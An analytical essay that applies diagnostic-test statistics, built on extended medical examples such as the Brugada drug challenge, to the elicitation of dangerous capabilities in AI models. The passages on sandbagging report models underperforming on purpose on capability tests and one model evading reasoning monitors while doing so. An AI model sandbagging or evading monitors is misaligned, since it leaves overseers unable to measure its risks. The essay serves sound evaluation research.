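# Sensitivity and specificity when dangerous AI capabilities must be elicited

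## Sensitivity, specificity and two-stage testing

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test separates subjects who have a condition from those who do not. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Doctors use both to describe blood tests, scans and screening programmes, and they are useful wherever a quick test has to stand in for a thorough one. AI developers and government institutes rely on such tests when they check new models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. A thorough check can take weeks of expert time, so they often use a quick one to decide which models to check thoroughly.

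### The two-by-two table

Sensitivity and specificity mean nothing until someone has established which cases are true cases. The procedure for doing this is the reference standard, which many medical texts call the gold standard. The textbook chapter *Diagnostics and Screening* describes it as an accepted and independent method of confirming what the test measured. It must be independent because any test looks perfect when judged against its own results. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) notes that the reference standard may cost too much or be too invasive for wide use, which is why people want a second, cheaper test.

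Monaghan and colleagues use prostate cancer as their example. The cheap test is PSA density, the blood level of a protein from the prostate divided by the volume of the gland, and the reference standard is a biopsy. Of 2,162 men who had both, 499 had clinically significant cancer. With a cutoff of 0.08, the test flagged 489 of them, a sensitivity of 98%, but cleared only 263 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, a specificity of 16%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6% and cut specificity to 3%. Raising it to 0.15 gave a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%. Sensitivity therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the test, and whoever sets the cutoff chooses whether to have more missed cancers or more false alarms. For simplicity, they also assume that the biopsy is always right.

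The same arithmetic works for AI models. Suppose a developer has 200 pairs to check, each made up of one model and one risk domain, say cyberattack or biological weapons. The reference standard is a long and expensive assessment, which would find the model capable in 20 of the pairs. The developer also has a cheap test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. A two-by-two table sets the results of the cheap test against the truth:

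| | Capable | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Test clears | 2 | 144 | 146 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity (18 of 20) and specificity (144 of 180) come from the table's columns. But the developer sees only whether a pair was flagged or cleared, and wants to know how likely that result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged pairs that are true cases, here 18 of 54, or 33%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared pairs that are non-cases, here 144 of 146, or 98.6%.

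Predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. If 100 of the 200 pairs were capable, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 90, miss 10 and raise 20 false alarms. The positive predictive value would rise to 82% and the negative predictive value would fall to 89%, so one in nine cleared pairs would be capable.

A high negative predictive value can also reflect the rarity of the capability more than the quality of the test. In the original example, 90% of the pairs were harmless before testing, and a clear result raises that figure only to 98.6%. A much worse test that missed half of the capable pairs would still have a negative predictive value of 93.5%. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, found the same pattern in simulations of tests for tropical diseases. With 1% to 5% of people infected, the negative predictive value stayed near 100%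 even when sensitivity was only about 80%.

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds that a subject is a true case, which separates the test's contribution from that of the base rate. For a flag, the ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. For a clear result, it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The odds before testing were 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 1 to 2, which is the 33% probability in the table, and a clear result lowers them to 1 to 72, a probability of 2 in 146. The course notes *HSCI 341 — Lesson 6* give a rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 strongly rules a disease in and one below 0.1 strongly rules it out. The test in the example meets neither threshold. At the same specificity, it would need a sensitivity above 92% to strongly rule a capability out.

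### Two tests in series

A positive predictive value of 33% is poor if a flag leads straight to a costly decision. It is quite acceptable if a flag leads only to another test. In two-stage testing every subject takes a cheap first test, the screen, and only the subjects it flags go on to a second, more expensive one, the full assessment. A subject counts as positive only if both tests flag it. If the two tests err independently of each other, their combined performance is:

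- net sensitivity = sensitivity of the first × sensitivity of the second
- net specificity = specificity of the first + (1 − specificity of the first) × specificity of the second

Gass works through an example in which positives from a first test, with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, are confirmed by a second test with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Net specificity rises to 99.85%, but net sensitivity falls to 76%, below that of either test alone. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, confirming positives gains specificity at the expense of sensitivity. The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent. Gass warns that tests that respond to the same biological process tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the net gain is likely to be smaller.

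HIV testing uses this scheme on a large scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses three tests in a row, and its *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) call for the highest sensitivity in the first and the highest specificity in the second and third. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) models a programme for 100,000 people, 1% of whom have HIV, which uses about 102,000 first tests, 4,920 second tests and 1,035 third tests. Requiring three positive results instead of two cuts false diagnoses from about 47 to about 1 and raises missed infections from 10 to 12. It adds less than half a percent to the cost, because nearly all the money goes on the first test. WHO also asks countries to check beforehand which products share false reactions, so that the later tests don't repeat the first test's errors.

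The arrangement works less well when the first stage looks for something other than the condition itself. Schleiss, Panther and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms*, calculated the yield of schemes for finding cytomegalovirus, an infection that can cause deafness. In one scheme, newborns get a virus test only if they fail two hearing tests. Among babies with hearing loss, sensitivity is 87% after the hearing tests, 85% after a saliva test and 79% after a urine test. But the scheme finds only 118 of the 500 infected babies in a hypothetical 100,000 births, less than a quarter, because most infected newborns have no hearing loss for the first stage to detect.

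With two-stage testing, the developer with 200 pairs fully assesses only the 54 that the screen flags. If a full assessment costs twenty times as much as a screen, this cuts the total cost by about two thirds. The 36 false alarms do little harm, because the full assessment will clear them. The 2 misses are more serious, because nobody looks at those pairs again and no improvement in the second stage can recover them.

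So the case for the scheme depends on the first stage having high sensitivity, and on the developer knowing what that sensitivity is. Suppose the developer believes it is 90% and it is really 50%. The screen then flags 46 pairs instead of 54 and misses 10 capable ones instead of 2. To the developer, this looks like a year with slightly fewer flagged pairs and slightly lower costs.

### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

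A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model could do itself or help a particular actor do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, separates this from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, describes tests ranging from automated question sets, which take days, to trials in which novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model's help. Developers commonly run the cheaper automated tests first and may err on the side of sending too many models on to further testing, since missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

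OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a current positive result, in which GPT‑6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Unlike a laboratory looking for an antibody in a blood sample, an AI tester has to get the model to perform, and the result depends on how the tester does it. Elicitation is the prompting, training, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers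 and keeping the best, using software to guide the model through repeated rounds of work, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers may also train a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker would still bring out. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

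Sometimes a model needs only a larger budget to show a capability. AISI has a simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish the exercise until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model.

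This is why the definition of a true case has to mention effort. For the table above, a model counts as capable if it reaches a stated success rate on the dangerous task under a reference elicitation, meaning a stated set of methods with a stated budget. Someone with better methods or more money may still elicit more capability. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

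A low score can also result from sandbagging, which *AI Sandbagging* defines as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The paper notes that both a model's developer and the model itself may have incentives for a low result. In its experiments, prompts were enough to make GPT‑4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of 2024, do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones. More recently, when OpenAI's testers pushed GPT‑6 Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This is evidence that the model can sandbag when instructed to, though OpenAI does not report that it did so unprompted. It also means that when a monitor flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that a low score is genuine.

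Researchers in the field currently claim little for negative results. Current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants.

### The assumption of a fixed sensitivity

Medical teaching usually treats sensitivity as a property of the test. Monaghan and colleagues call sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance", unlike predictive values, which change with the base rate. They imagine applying the same PSA density cutoff to a new group of 2,162 men, of whom 10 or 1,000 have prostate cancer instead of 499. They see no reason to expect a different share of the men with cancer to test positive.

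Adding more ill men to a group does not change the chance that any one of them tests positive, so the argument is sound when, as in the thought experiment, their illness stays the same. The conclusion would not follow if the cancers in the second group were smaller or otherwise harder for the test to detect. Monaghan and colleagues acknowledge in a parenthesis that both figures can vary with study design and population, and such variation is well known in medicine.

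The assumption is that the test is as likely to flag a true case in the group where it is used as in the group where its sensitivity was measured. A developer whose screen caught 18 of 20 capable pairs relies on this assumption when expecting the screen to miss one capable pair in ten in the next generation of models. That expectation holds only if the screen's prompts, tools and token budget bring out the capability as often in the new models as in the old ones, and the new models don't sandbag more often or more skilfully.

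## How fixed sensitivity is in medicine

The argument for fixed sensitivity is that a disease leaves a marker in the body, such as an antibody, a bacterium or an abnormal cell, and the test doesn't affect whether the marker is there. A test that finds the marker in 90% of patients with the disease at one hospital should therefore find it in 90% of those at the next. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) traces this view to an influential article by Ledley and Lusted, who held that sensitivity depends on the biology of the disease, not on who takes the test.

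Barton and colleagues reject the view that a test's sensitivity is fixed, arguing that it can vary between groups even when each patient's result is fixed. Suppose that 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor, and that a laboratory test detects this antibody without error. The test then has a sensitivity of 80% for the disease. But in juvenile arthritis, rheumatoid factor is more common among patients who fell ill at a later age, so the same test would be less sensitive in those who fell ill younger.

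They therefore define sensitivity relative to a group, as the share of its members with the disease who would test positive if tested. A published figure is an estimate of that share, based on a sample that may not represent the group and a reference standard that may be wrong about some patients.

### Patients who are harder to detect

A test's sensitivity or specificity can vary with the kind of patients who take it, which is called the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) credit the first description to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Sensitivity and specificity would be constant if the test were perfect, or if the disease were all-or-nothing and errors were equally likely in everyone,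 but Usher-Smith and colleagues say these conditions rarely hold.

Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait. A person has diabetes, for example, if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but any measurement of it contains some error. A patient whose true level is 7.1 can easily get a reading below the cutoff, while a patient at 12 almost never will, so sensitivity depends on what share of the diabetics in a group are close to 7.0. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by shifting the population's glucose levels up or down while keeping the cutoff and the measurement error the same. As the disease became rarer, a larger share of the cases were borderline, and sensitivity fell. Over the range they tried, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%.

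How common a disease is doesn't by itself determine a test's sensitivity and specificity. In the simulation with a single bell-shaped population, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when a fifth of the people were ill. In a second simulation, also with a fifth of the people ill, the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the figures were 98% and 99%. Monaghan and colleagues' thought experiment changed only the number of ill men, but in practice the severity of the illness tends to change too.

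Researchers can create the second situation by accident when they recruit patients from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads two studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's. The test misses 3% of infections on the first study's figures and 28% on the second's. An AI developer would make the same mistake by testing a screen only on models far above or far below the threshold for a dangerous capability.

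Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, only about a third of which showed a significant association between disease prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Where there was an association, specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

A test's sensitivity can differ between populations even for an infection, which, unlike high blood sugar, is either present or absent. *Helicobacter pylori* is a bacterium that lives in the stomach and raises the risk of stomach cancer. A pathologist can look for it in a stained slice of stomach tissue (histology), and a laboratory can look for its DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which is usually more sensitive. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared the two methods in people with indigestion in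 Portugal and Mozambique, using PCR as the reference standard. Histology identified 100 of 104 infected Portuguese (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%). The staining and scoring were the same in both countries, and the same experienced pathologists read the slides.

The likely explanation is that the Mozambicans had fewer bacteria. Among patients who were positive on both tests, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only mild colonisation, against 5.0% of the Portuguese. This evidence is indirect, because the pathologists could grade colonisation only where they saw bacteria, so the 32 infections they missed have no grade. Lunet and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. Leaving out patients who reported earlier treatment hardly changed the gap, and histology on samples from several parts of the stomach still found only 66.7% of the Mozambican infections. The laboratories prepared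 the DNA differently in the two countries, but if PCR missed some Mozambican infections, the true sensitivity of histology there was probably even lower.

PCR detected the infection in 98.1% of the Portuguese and 93.1% of the Mozambicans, while histology detected it in 95.3% and 63.7%. A researcher with only the histology slides would have concluded that the infection was a third less common among the Mozambicans, and could not have discovered the error from the slides alone.

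### When the meaning of a result changes

Variation in a test's sensitivity matters to its user mainly because it can change the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a result should shift the odds. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for variation that changes this ratio. They analysed cervical smears from 1,781 women. The reference standard was an examination of the cervix, followed by a biopsy if the examination showed anything abnormal. Some of the women had come for routine screening, and doctors had referred the others to a clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal.

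| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with lesions | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of an abnormal smear | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a normal smear | 0.32 | 0.12 |

An abnormal smear is strong evidence of a lesion in routine screening but weak evidence in the clinic. A normal smear is weak evidence against a lesion in routine screening but strong evidence in the clinic. A screening programme that used the sensitivity measured in the clinic would expect to miss 7% of lesions but would miss 30%.

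There are at least two reasons for the gap. The women at the clinic had already had an abnormal smear, so their lesions were probably of a kind that smears detect. The people reading the slides also knew each woman's history and may have looked harder or judged more severely when they expected to find something. When pathologists read the same slides blind, without this information, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the clinic, which narrowed the gap from 23 points to 14. After Elie and Coste adjusted for other factors, the setting affected the likelihood ratios of the ordinary readings but had no detectable effect on those of the blind readings.

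Age showed a different pattern. In the adjusted analysis of the ordinary readings, it affected sensitivity and specificity but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios. The word "detectable" is needed here, because the two ratios together determine both rates. If F is the likelihood ratio of a flag and C is that of a clear result, then

- specificity = (F − 1) / (F − C)
- sensitivity = F × (1 − specificity)

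If the positive and negative likelihood ratios were both the same in two groups, sensitivity and specificity would be the same too, but one ratio can stay constant while the other changes. Suppose a test flags 60% of cases and 5% of non-cases in one group, and 90% and 7.5% in another. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 12 in both groups, so if the odds before testing are 1 to 9, a flagged subject has a 57% probability of being a true case in either group. But a subject the test clears has a 4.5% probability of being a case in the first group and 1.2% in the second. Someone who acts only on flags could ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who uses the test as a screen and never looks again at the subjects it clears.

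The likelihood ratio for a positive result can also vary widely. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose ratio was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 mm Hg and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. By the usual threshold of 10, a positive result is strong evidence of the disease only in the first group.

### The Brugada drug challenge

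In all these cases the marker existed before anyone tested for it, even when the test missed it. In a provocation test, the clinician gives the patient a drug or has them exercise to produce the sign being tested for. This is the closest medical parallel to an AI evaluation, in which the tester's prompts, tools and budget help bring out the behaviour that the tester then scores.

Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder of heart rhythm that can cause sudden death. Cardiologists diagnose it from the Type 1 pattern, an arched elevation in part of the electrocardiogram (ECG) recorded over the right side of the chest. The pattern comes and goes, so many patients have a normal ECG when a doctor examines them. The doctor can then infuse a sodium channel blocker, a drug that slows electrical conduction in the heart, to see whether the pattern appears. Up to 80% of patients with the syndrome are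 diagnosed through this drug challenge, according to *ECG Markers of Positive Drug Challenge With Ajmaline*.

Wilde, Amin and colleagues (2023), in *Use, misuse, and pitfalls of the drug challenge test in the diagnosis*, attribute the pattern to slow conduction in one region of the right ventricle. Genes, scarring, fever and drugs can all contribute to the slowing, and the pattern appears once their combined effect is large enough. The challenge therefore measures how strongly a person's heart reacts to sodium channel blockade at that moment, and an ECG cutoff, an elevation of at least 2 mm, turns the strength of that reaction into a yes or no result.

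To calculate the sensitivity of the challenge, researchers need people who are known to have the syndrome. There is no gold standard for this apart from the Type 1 pattern itself, so they have used three substitutes. Wilde and colleagues report these sensitivities for the two best-studied drugs, ajmaline and flecainide:

| People counted as true cases | Ajmaline | Flecainide |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers of their family's variant of the gene *SCN5A* | 76–80% | 77% |
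| Patients whose pattern comes and goes without a drug | 100% | 68% |
| Relatives who must have passed the disorder on | 100% | 77% |

Each substitute has a weakness. The syndrome's inheritance is complex, and a carrier of the variant may never develop it, so some carriers' negative results may be correct. Patients whose pattern has appeared without a drug are probably the easiest to provoke. The third row includes people who link two affected relatives in a family tree, and Wilde and colleagues suspect that it overstates sensitivity. After someone tests negative, doctors probably don't test that person's close relatives, so families with a missed case are less likely to be in the sample.

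Early results were better than later ones. In a study from 2000, all 11 carriers tested positive on the challenge, and none of their 8 relatives without the variant did. With more patients, sensitivity among carriers fell below 80%. *Diagnostic value of flecainide testing in unmasking SCN5A-related Brugada syndrome* (2006) reported a specificity of 80% for flecainide, so one in five people without the variant tested positive.

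The 68% in the table comes from *Intravenous drug challenge using flecainide and ajmaline in patients with Brugada syndrome*, in which 22 patients received both drugs. Ajmaline brought out or strengthened the pattern in all 22, and flecainide in only 15. The two drugs slowed conduction by the same amount, so the difference seems to come from the choice of drug rather than from a weak dose of flecainide. Flecainide may work against the pattern by also suppressing a second electrical current, which it did in isolated cells at about a fourteenth of the concentration that ajmaline needed.

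Doctors disagree about how much a negative drug challenge proves. Wilde and colleagues conclude that a negative result with ajmaline makes Brugada syndrome highly unlikely, but they are more cautious about flecainide. *Brugada syndrome management* warns that about a quarter of drug tests may be falsely negative. Both positions can be right if that figure covers all the drugs or counts gene carriers as true cases. Chauveau, Le Vavasseur and Chevalier (2017), in *Delayed diagnosis of Brugada syndrome in a patient*, describe a 29-year-old man who survived a cardiac arrest, had a negative flecainide challenge and was later found to have the syndrome. They advise doctors in such cases to keep monitoring the ECG and to consider a second challenge with another drug.

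### False positives and the choice of dose

A provocation strong enough to bring out the pattern in every patient may also bring it out in other people. Wilde and colleagues cite studies in which ajmaline produced the pattern in nearly 5% of control subjects and in 27% of patients with atrioventricular nodal reentrant tachycardia, a generally benign disorder that causes a racing heartbeat. Hasdemir and colleagues, who tested the tachycardia patients, took this as a sign that many of them had concealed Brugada syndrome. Wilde and colleagues conclude from the same results that the test has poor specificity. Without a gold standard, the ECGs alone can't show which interpretation is right.

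More recent evidence favours the second reading. In *Type 1 Brugada Pattern May Be Provoked by Ajmaline*, Ensam, Scrocco and colleagues (2024) gave the full dose to 100 healthy volunteers with normal ECGs and no family history of sudden death. Three developed the pattern. None of them showed it without the drug in later monitoring, and none had a suspicious *SCN5A* variant.

A false-positive rate of 3% is low for a test that doctors give only to people they already suspect of having the disease, but too high for mass screening. If one person in 1,000 had the syndrome, screening 100,000 people would find at most 100 true cases and produce about 3,000 false positives. Wilde and colleagues consider the challenge inappropriate for people with no suspicious ECG, symptoms or family history.

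The missing gold standard also makes it hard to compare drugs. In similar groups of patients in Canada and the United Kingdom, the odds of a positive result were about nine times as high with ajmaline as with procainamide, which Canadian doctors use. Wilde and colleagues cite this as evidence that ajmaline is much more sensitive, but add that procainamide is perhaps more specific. A count of positive results can't show how much of the difference comes from extra cases detected and how much from extra false positives.

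The same problem arises with the dose of a single drug. The recommended dose of ajmaline is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Higher doses produce the pattern in more people, but Wilde and colleagues advise against them because they lead to overdiagnosis. Raising the dose works much like lowering the cutoff of the PSA density test. Placing the electrodes higher on the chest also makes the challenge more sensitive, but nobody has directly studied how it affects specificity.

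Experts have changed their minds about what a positive drug challenge proves. Their 2002 and 2005 consensus statements required other evidence as well to diagnose Brugada syndrome, but the 2013 statement accepted a drug-induced pattern by itself. Some cardiologists criticized that standard as too broad. In 2016 a new consensus again called for other evidence, mainly because ajmaline had produced so many positives in people not suspected of having the syndrome. The scoring system that followed gives a drug-induced pattern 2 points, enough only for a "possible" diagnosis, and a spontaneous one 3.5. *Idiopathic Ventricular Fibrillation* notes that European guidelines have since made a similar change.

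A healthy person with a positive challenge and no other sign would therefore have had no diagnosis in 2012, Brugada syndrome in 2014 and possible Brugada syndrome in 2017, even if their heart had not changed. The 2013 rule made the challenge its own reference standard. A positive result was enough to count someone as a true case, so the challenge could hardly produce a false positive.

The challenge does help somewhat in predicting danger. Wilde and colleagues pooled several studies of people without symptoms and found that the rate of life-threatening events was 0.88% a year for those with a spontaneous pattern and 0.29% for those whose pattern appeared only with a drug. Suspected patients with a negative challenge have an even lower risk. A sign that appears only under provocation seems to indicate a real but smaller risk, which a score can express better than a yes or no.

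### The inconclusive result

The challenge can itself set off dangerous heart rhythms. Across the studies that Wilde and colleagues reviewed, this happened in about 1.4% of tests on average, and in as many as 10.7% in one study. Doctors therefore stop the infusion as soon as the pattern appears, or if extra heartbeats occur or the QRS complex (the part of the ECG that shows the signal spreading through the ventricles) widens by 30% or more.

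Because of these stopping rules, the challenge has three possible results. It is positive if the Type 1 pattern appears at any dose, and negative if the patient receives the whole target dose without it. If the doctor has to stop before the target dose and the pattern hasn't appeared, the result is inconclusive.

Recording tests that were stopped early as negative could hide many cases. Wilde and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of the positive tests showed the pattern only after the QRS complex had widened by more than 30%. Had the doctors always stopped at 30% and recorded those tests as negative, they would have cleared patients who were about to test positive.

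Doctors use a similar rule when they test for coronary artery disease by making the heart work harder. In dobutamine stress echocardiography, the patient receives a drug that speeds up the heart while a doctor watches the heart's walls on ultrasound. A wall that moves normally at rest and abnormally under stress is probably short of blood. The target heart rate is 85% of the patient's predicted maximum, which doctors commonly estimate as 220 minus age. The target is therefore 153 beats a minute for a 40-year-old and about 123 for a 75-year-old. A new abnormality makes the test positive at any heart rate, but it is negative only if the heart reaches the target without one.

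*Quality Assessment in Dobutamine Stress Echocardiography* (Hawthorne, Johri and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 467 dobutamine stress echocardiograms at a Boston hospital. Of these, 69 were positive, 314 were negative and 84 (18%) were non-diagnostic, meaning that the patient's heart rate did not reach its target and the test showed no abnormality. Twelve of the 84 patients then had nuclear imaging of the heart's blood supply, and 6 tested positive. Another 12 had a catheter X-ray of the coronary arteries, and 7 tested positive.

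These patients were not a random sample. Their doctors presumably chose the most worrying cases for follow-up, so we can't infer that half of the 84 were ill. But at least 13 of the 84 had a positive follow-up test, and a two-result scheme would have recorded all 13 as healthy.

Non-diagnostic results also do not occur at random. Hawthorne and colleagues found them more often in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, a slow resting heartbeat or an age below 60. Patients with the highest combination of these risk factors had a 38% chance of a non-diagnostic test. An incomplete test is especially poor reassurance for patients with diabetes. In an earlier study that they cite, 31% of diabetic patients who showed no abnormality but missed the target had a serious cardiac event within 28 months, compared with 36% of those with a positive test. Excluding non-diagnostic tests from the count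 would therefore remove many of the patients for whom the test is most likely to fail.

The sensitivity of an exercise test depends on whether the patient exercises hard enough. *New Exercise-Dipyridamole Combined Test for Nuclear Cardiology in Insufficient Effort* (Vidal Cortinas, Beretta and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of heart scans in which sensitivity was 93% in patients who had exercised hard enough and 71% in those who had not. Sensitivity in the latter group rose to 89% when patients also received dipyridamole, a drug that widens the blood vessels.

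Vidal Cortinas and colleagues made this their routine. If a patient could not reach 85% of the predicted maximum, they gave the drug while the patient kept pedalling. For severe narrowing of the arteries, the combined test had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 95% for the drug alone and 90% for sufficient exercise alone. The difference between 97% and 90% could easily be chance. All three figures are probably too high, because doctors mostly waited for a positive scan before ordering the X-ray examination that served as the reference standard, so patients whose disease the scan had missed seldom entered the study. The practice of strengthening an insufficient provocation, instead of accepting its negative result, doesn't depend on these figures.

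### A standard dose and an indifferent subject

Provocation tests share the main difficulty of AI evaluations, which is that a negative result means little until one knows how hard the tester tried. Doctors deal with this partly by agreeing on a dose. For an intravenous challenge, Wilde and colleagues list 1 mg/kg for ajmaline, 2 mg/kg up to 150 mg for flecainide and 10 to 15 mg/kg up to 1,000 mg for procainamide, each with an infusion time or rate. An agreed dose makes negative results comparable between hospitals and defines when a test has been too short to count as negative, though it doesn't remove false results.

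One gap in the agreement is the dose of oral flecainide, which doctors give where intravenous drugs are unavailable. *Low-dose oral flecainide provocation test for Brugada syndrome* (Nguyen Thanh, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses three cases to argue that 200 mg may be enough, where earlier studies had used 300 to 400 mg. Three cases can show that the lower dose sometimes works, but they can't establish how often it fails.

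AI testers have no agreed standard for how much effort to put into eliciting a capability, even in common cases. One team may stop at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million, with different tools and prompts, and both may report that the model failed. Without an agreed target, testers also can't clearly tell when a test has fallen short, so AI evaluation has no settled equivalent of an inconclusive result in medicine.

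Medicine's other advantage is that the organ under test doesn't react differently because someone is testing it. Ajmaline acts on the heart in the same way whether or not the patient wants a diagnosis. Patients can exaggerate or hold back, and psychologists have tests for feigned impairment, but nobody can decide to suppress a Type 1 pattern. When something does mask the sign, doctors usually know about it and can remove it. For example, beta-blockers make stress echocardiography less sensitive to a narrowed artery, so the Boston hospital had patients stop taking them 24 to 48 hours before the test.

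A patient can underperform on an exercise bicycle test by giving up early, but the heart rate shows this, and the doctor can record the test as insufficient or add a drug. Someone testing an AI model can count the tokens it uses, but a sandbagging model can use as many as one that is trying to succeed.

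## What counts as a capable model

Researchers studying the drug challenge for Brugada syndrome got different sensitivities for the same drug depending on whom they counted as true cases. AI testers have the further difficulty that a model may fail at a task with one prompt and succeed with another, so they first have to decide what it means for a model to be capable of a task.

### Success, coincidence and "trying"

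In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin say most machine learning researchers implicitly hold that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. On this view a failure proves little, because the model might have succeeded under other conditions. They accept this, but they think the view also counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. Memorised answers raise the same problem in real tests. GPT‑4 had largely memorised one public set of cause-and-effect problems, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that it can reason about causes.

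Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional analysis, in which a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They don't mean that the model has intentions. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. To check this, they suggest a behavioural test with two parts:

- The output changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task.
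- The output stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

A model that is adding will change its answer to "what is 23 + 34" if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". A model that was told to output 57 will still answer 57 when the number changes. To evaluate a model, the tester runs many versions of the task under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts. The model counts as capable if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions.

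Discarding non-attempts matters a lot for dangerous capabilities because a refusal is not an attempt. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for a working exploit and writes one for each of the other 5, it succeeds on 5% of requests but on every attempt. Harding and Sharadin would lean towards calling it capable, though they warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts. They think safety training with human feedback mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks, without much changing how often it succeeds when it tries.

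Sandbagging is harder to account for. A model that always gave the correct sum plus one would pass both parts of the test, since its answer would change with the numbers and not with the wording. The tester would then record its sandbagging as honest failure. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour can't always show what an output is directed at, and that testers may have to examine the computation inside the model.

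The analysis also depends on what counts as part of the model and what counts as a background condition. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They treat everything around this function as background conditions, including the prompt, the tokenizer that turns text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token from the scores, and any content filters or tools. A better prompt can therefore reveal an ability the model already had. Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the core function, so they count the result as a new model. But they allow that if very little training brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence the original model had it. They also describe the boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that very elaborate software around a model may be best treated as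 part of a new model.

### A working definition

The conditional analysis makes it possible to confirm an ability but not to rule one out, because it asks whether suitable conditions exist and nobody can try them all. A tester who wants to calculate sensitivity and specificity has to sort every model into one group or the other, and so has to stop searching at some point. The reference elicitation says where. It is a list of methods, each with a budget. If p(m, e) is the success rate of model m under method e, then

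- m is capable if the highest value of p(m, e), over all the methods e on the list, is at least the stated success rate.

The list may include fine-tuning, unlike Harding and Sharadin's background conditions, since an attacker may be able to fine-tune too. Their point about coincidence still applies to scoring, so a correct answer that the model memorised or found in the prompt shouldn't count as a success.

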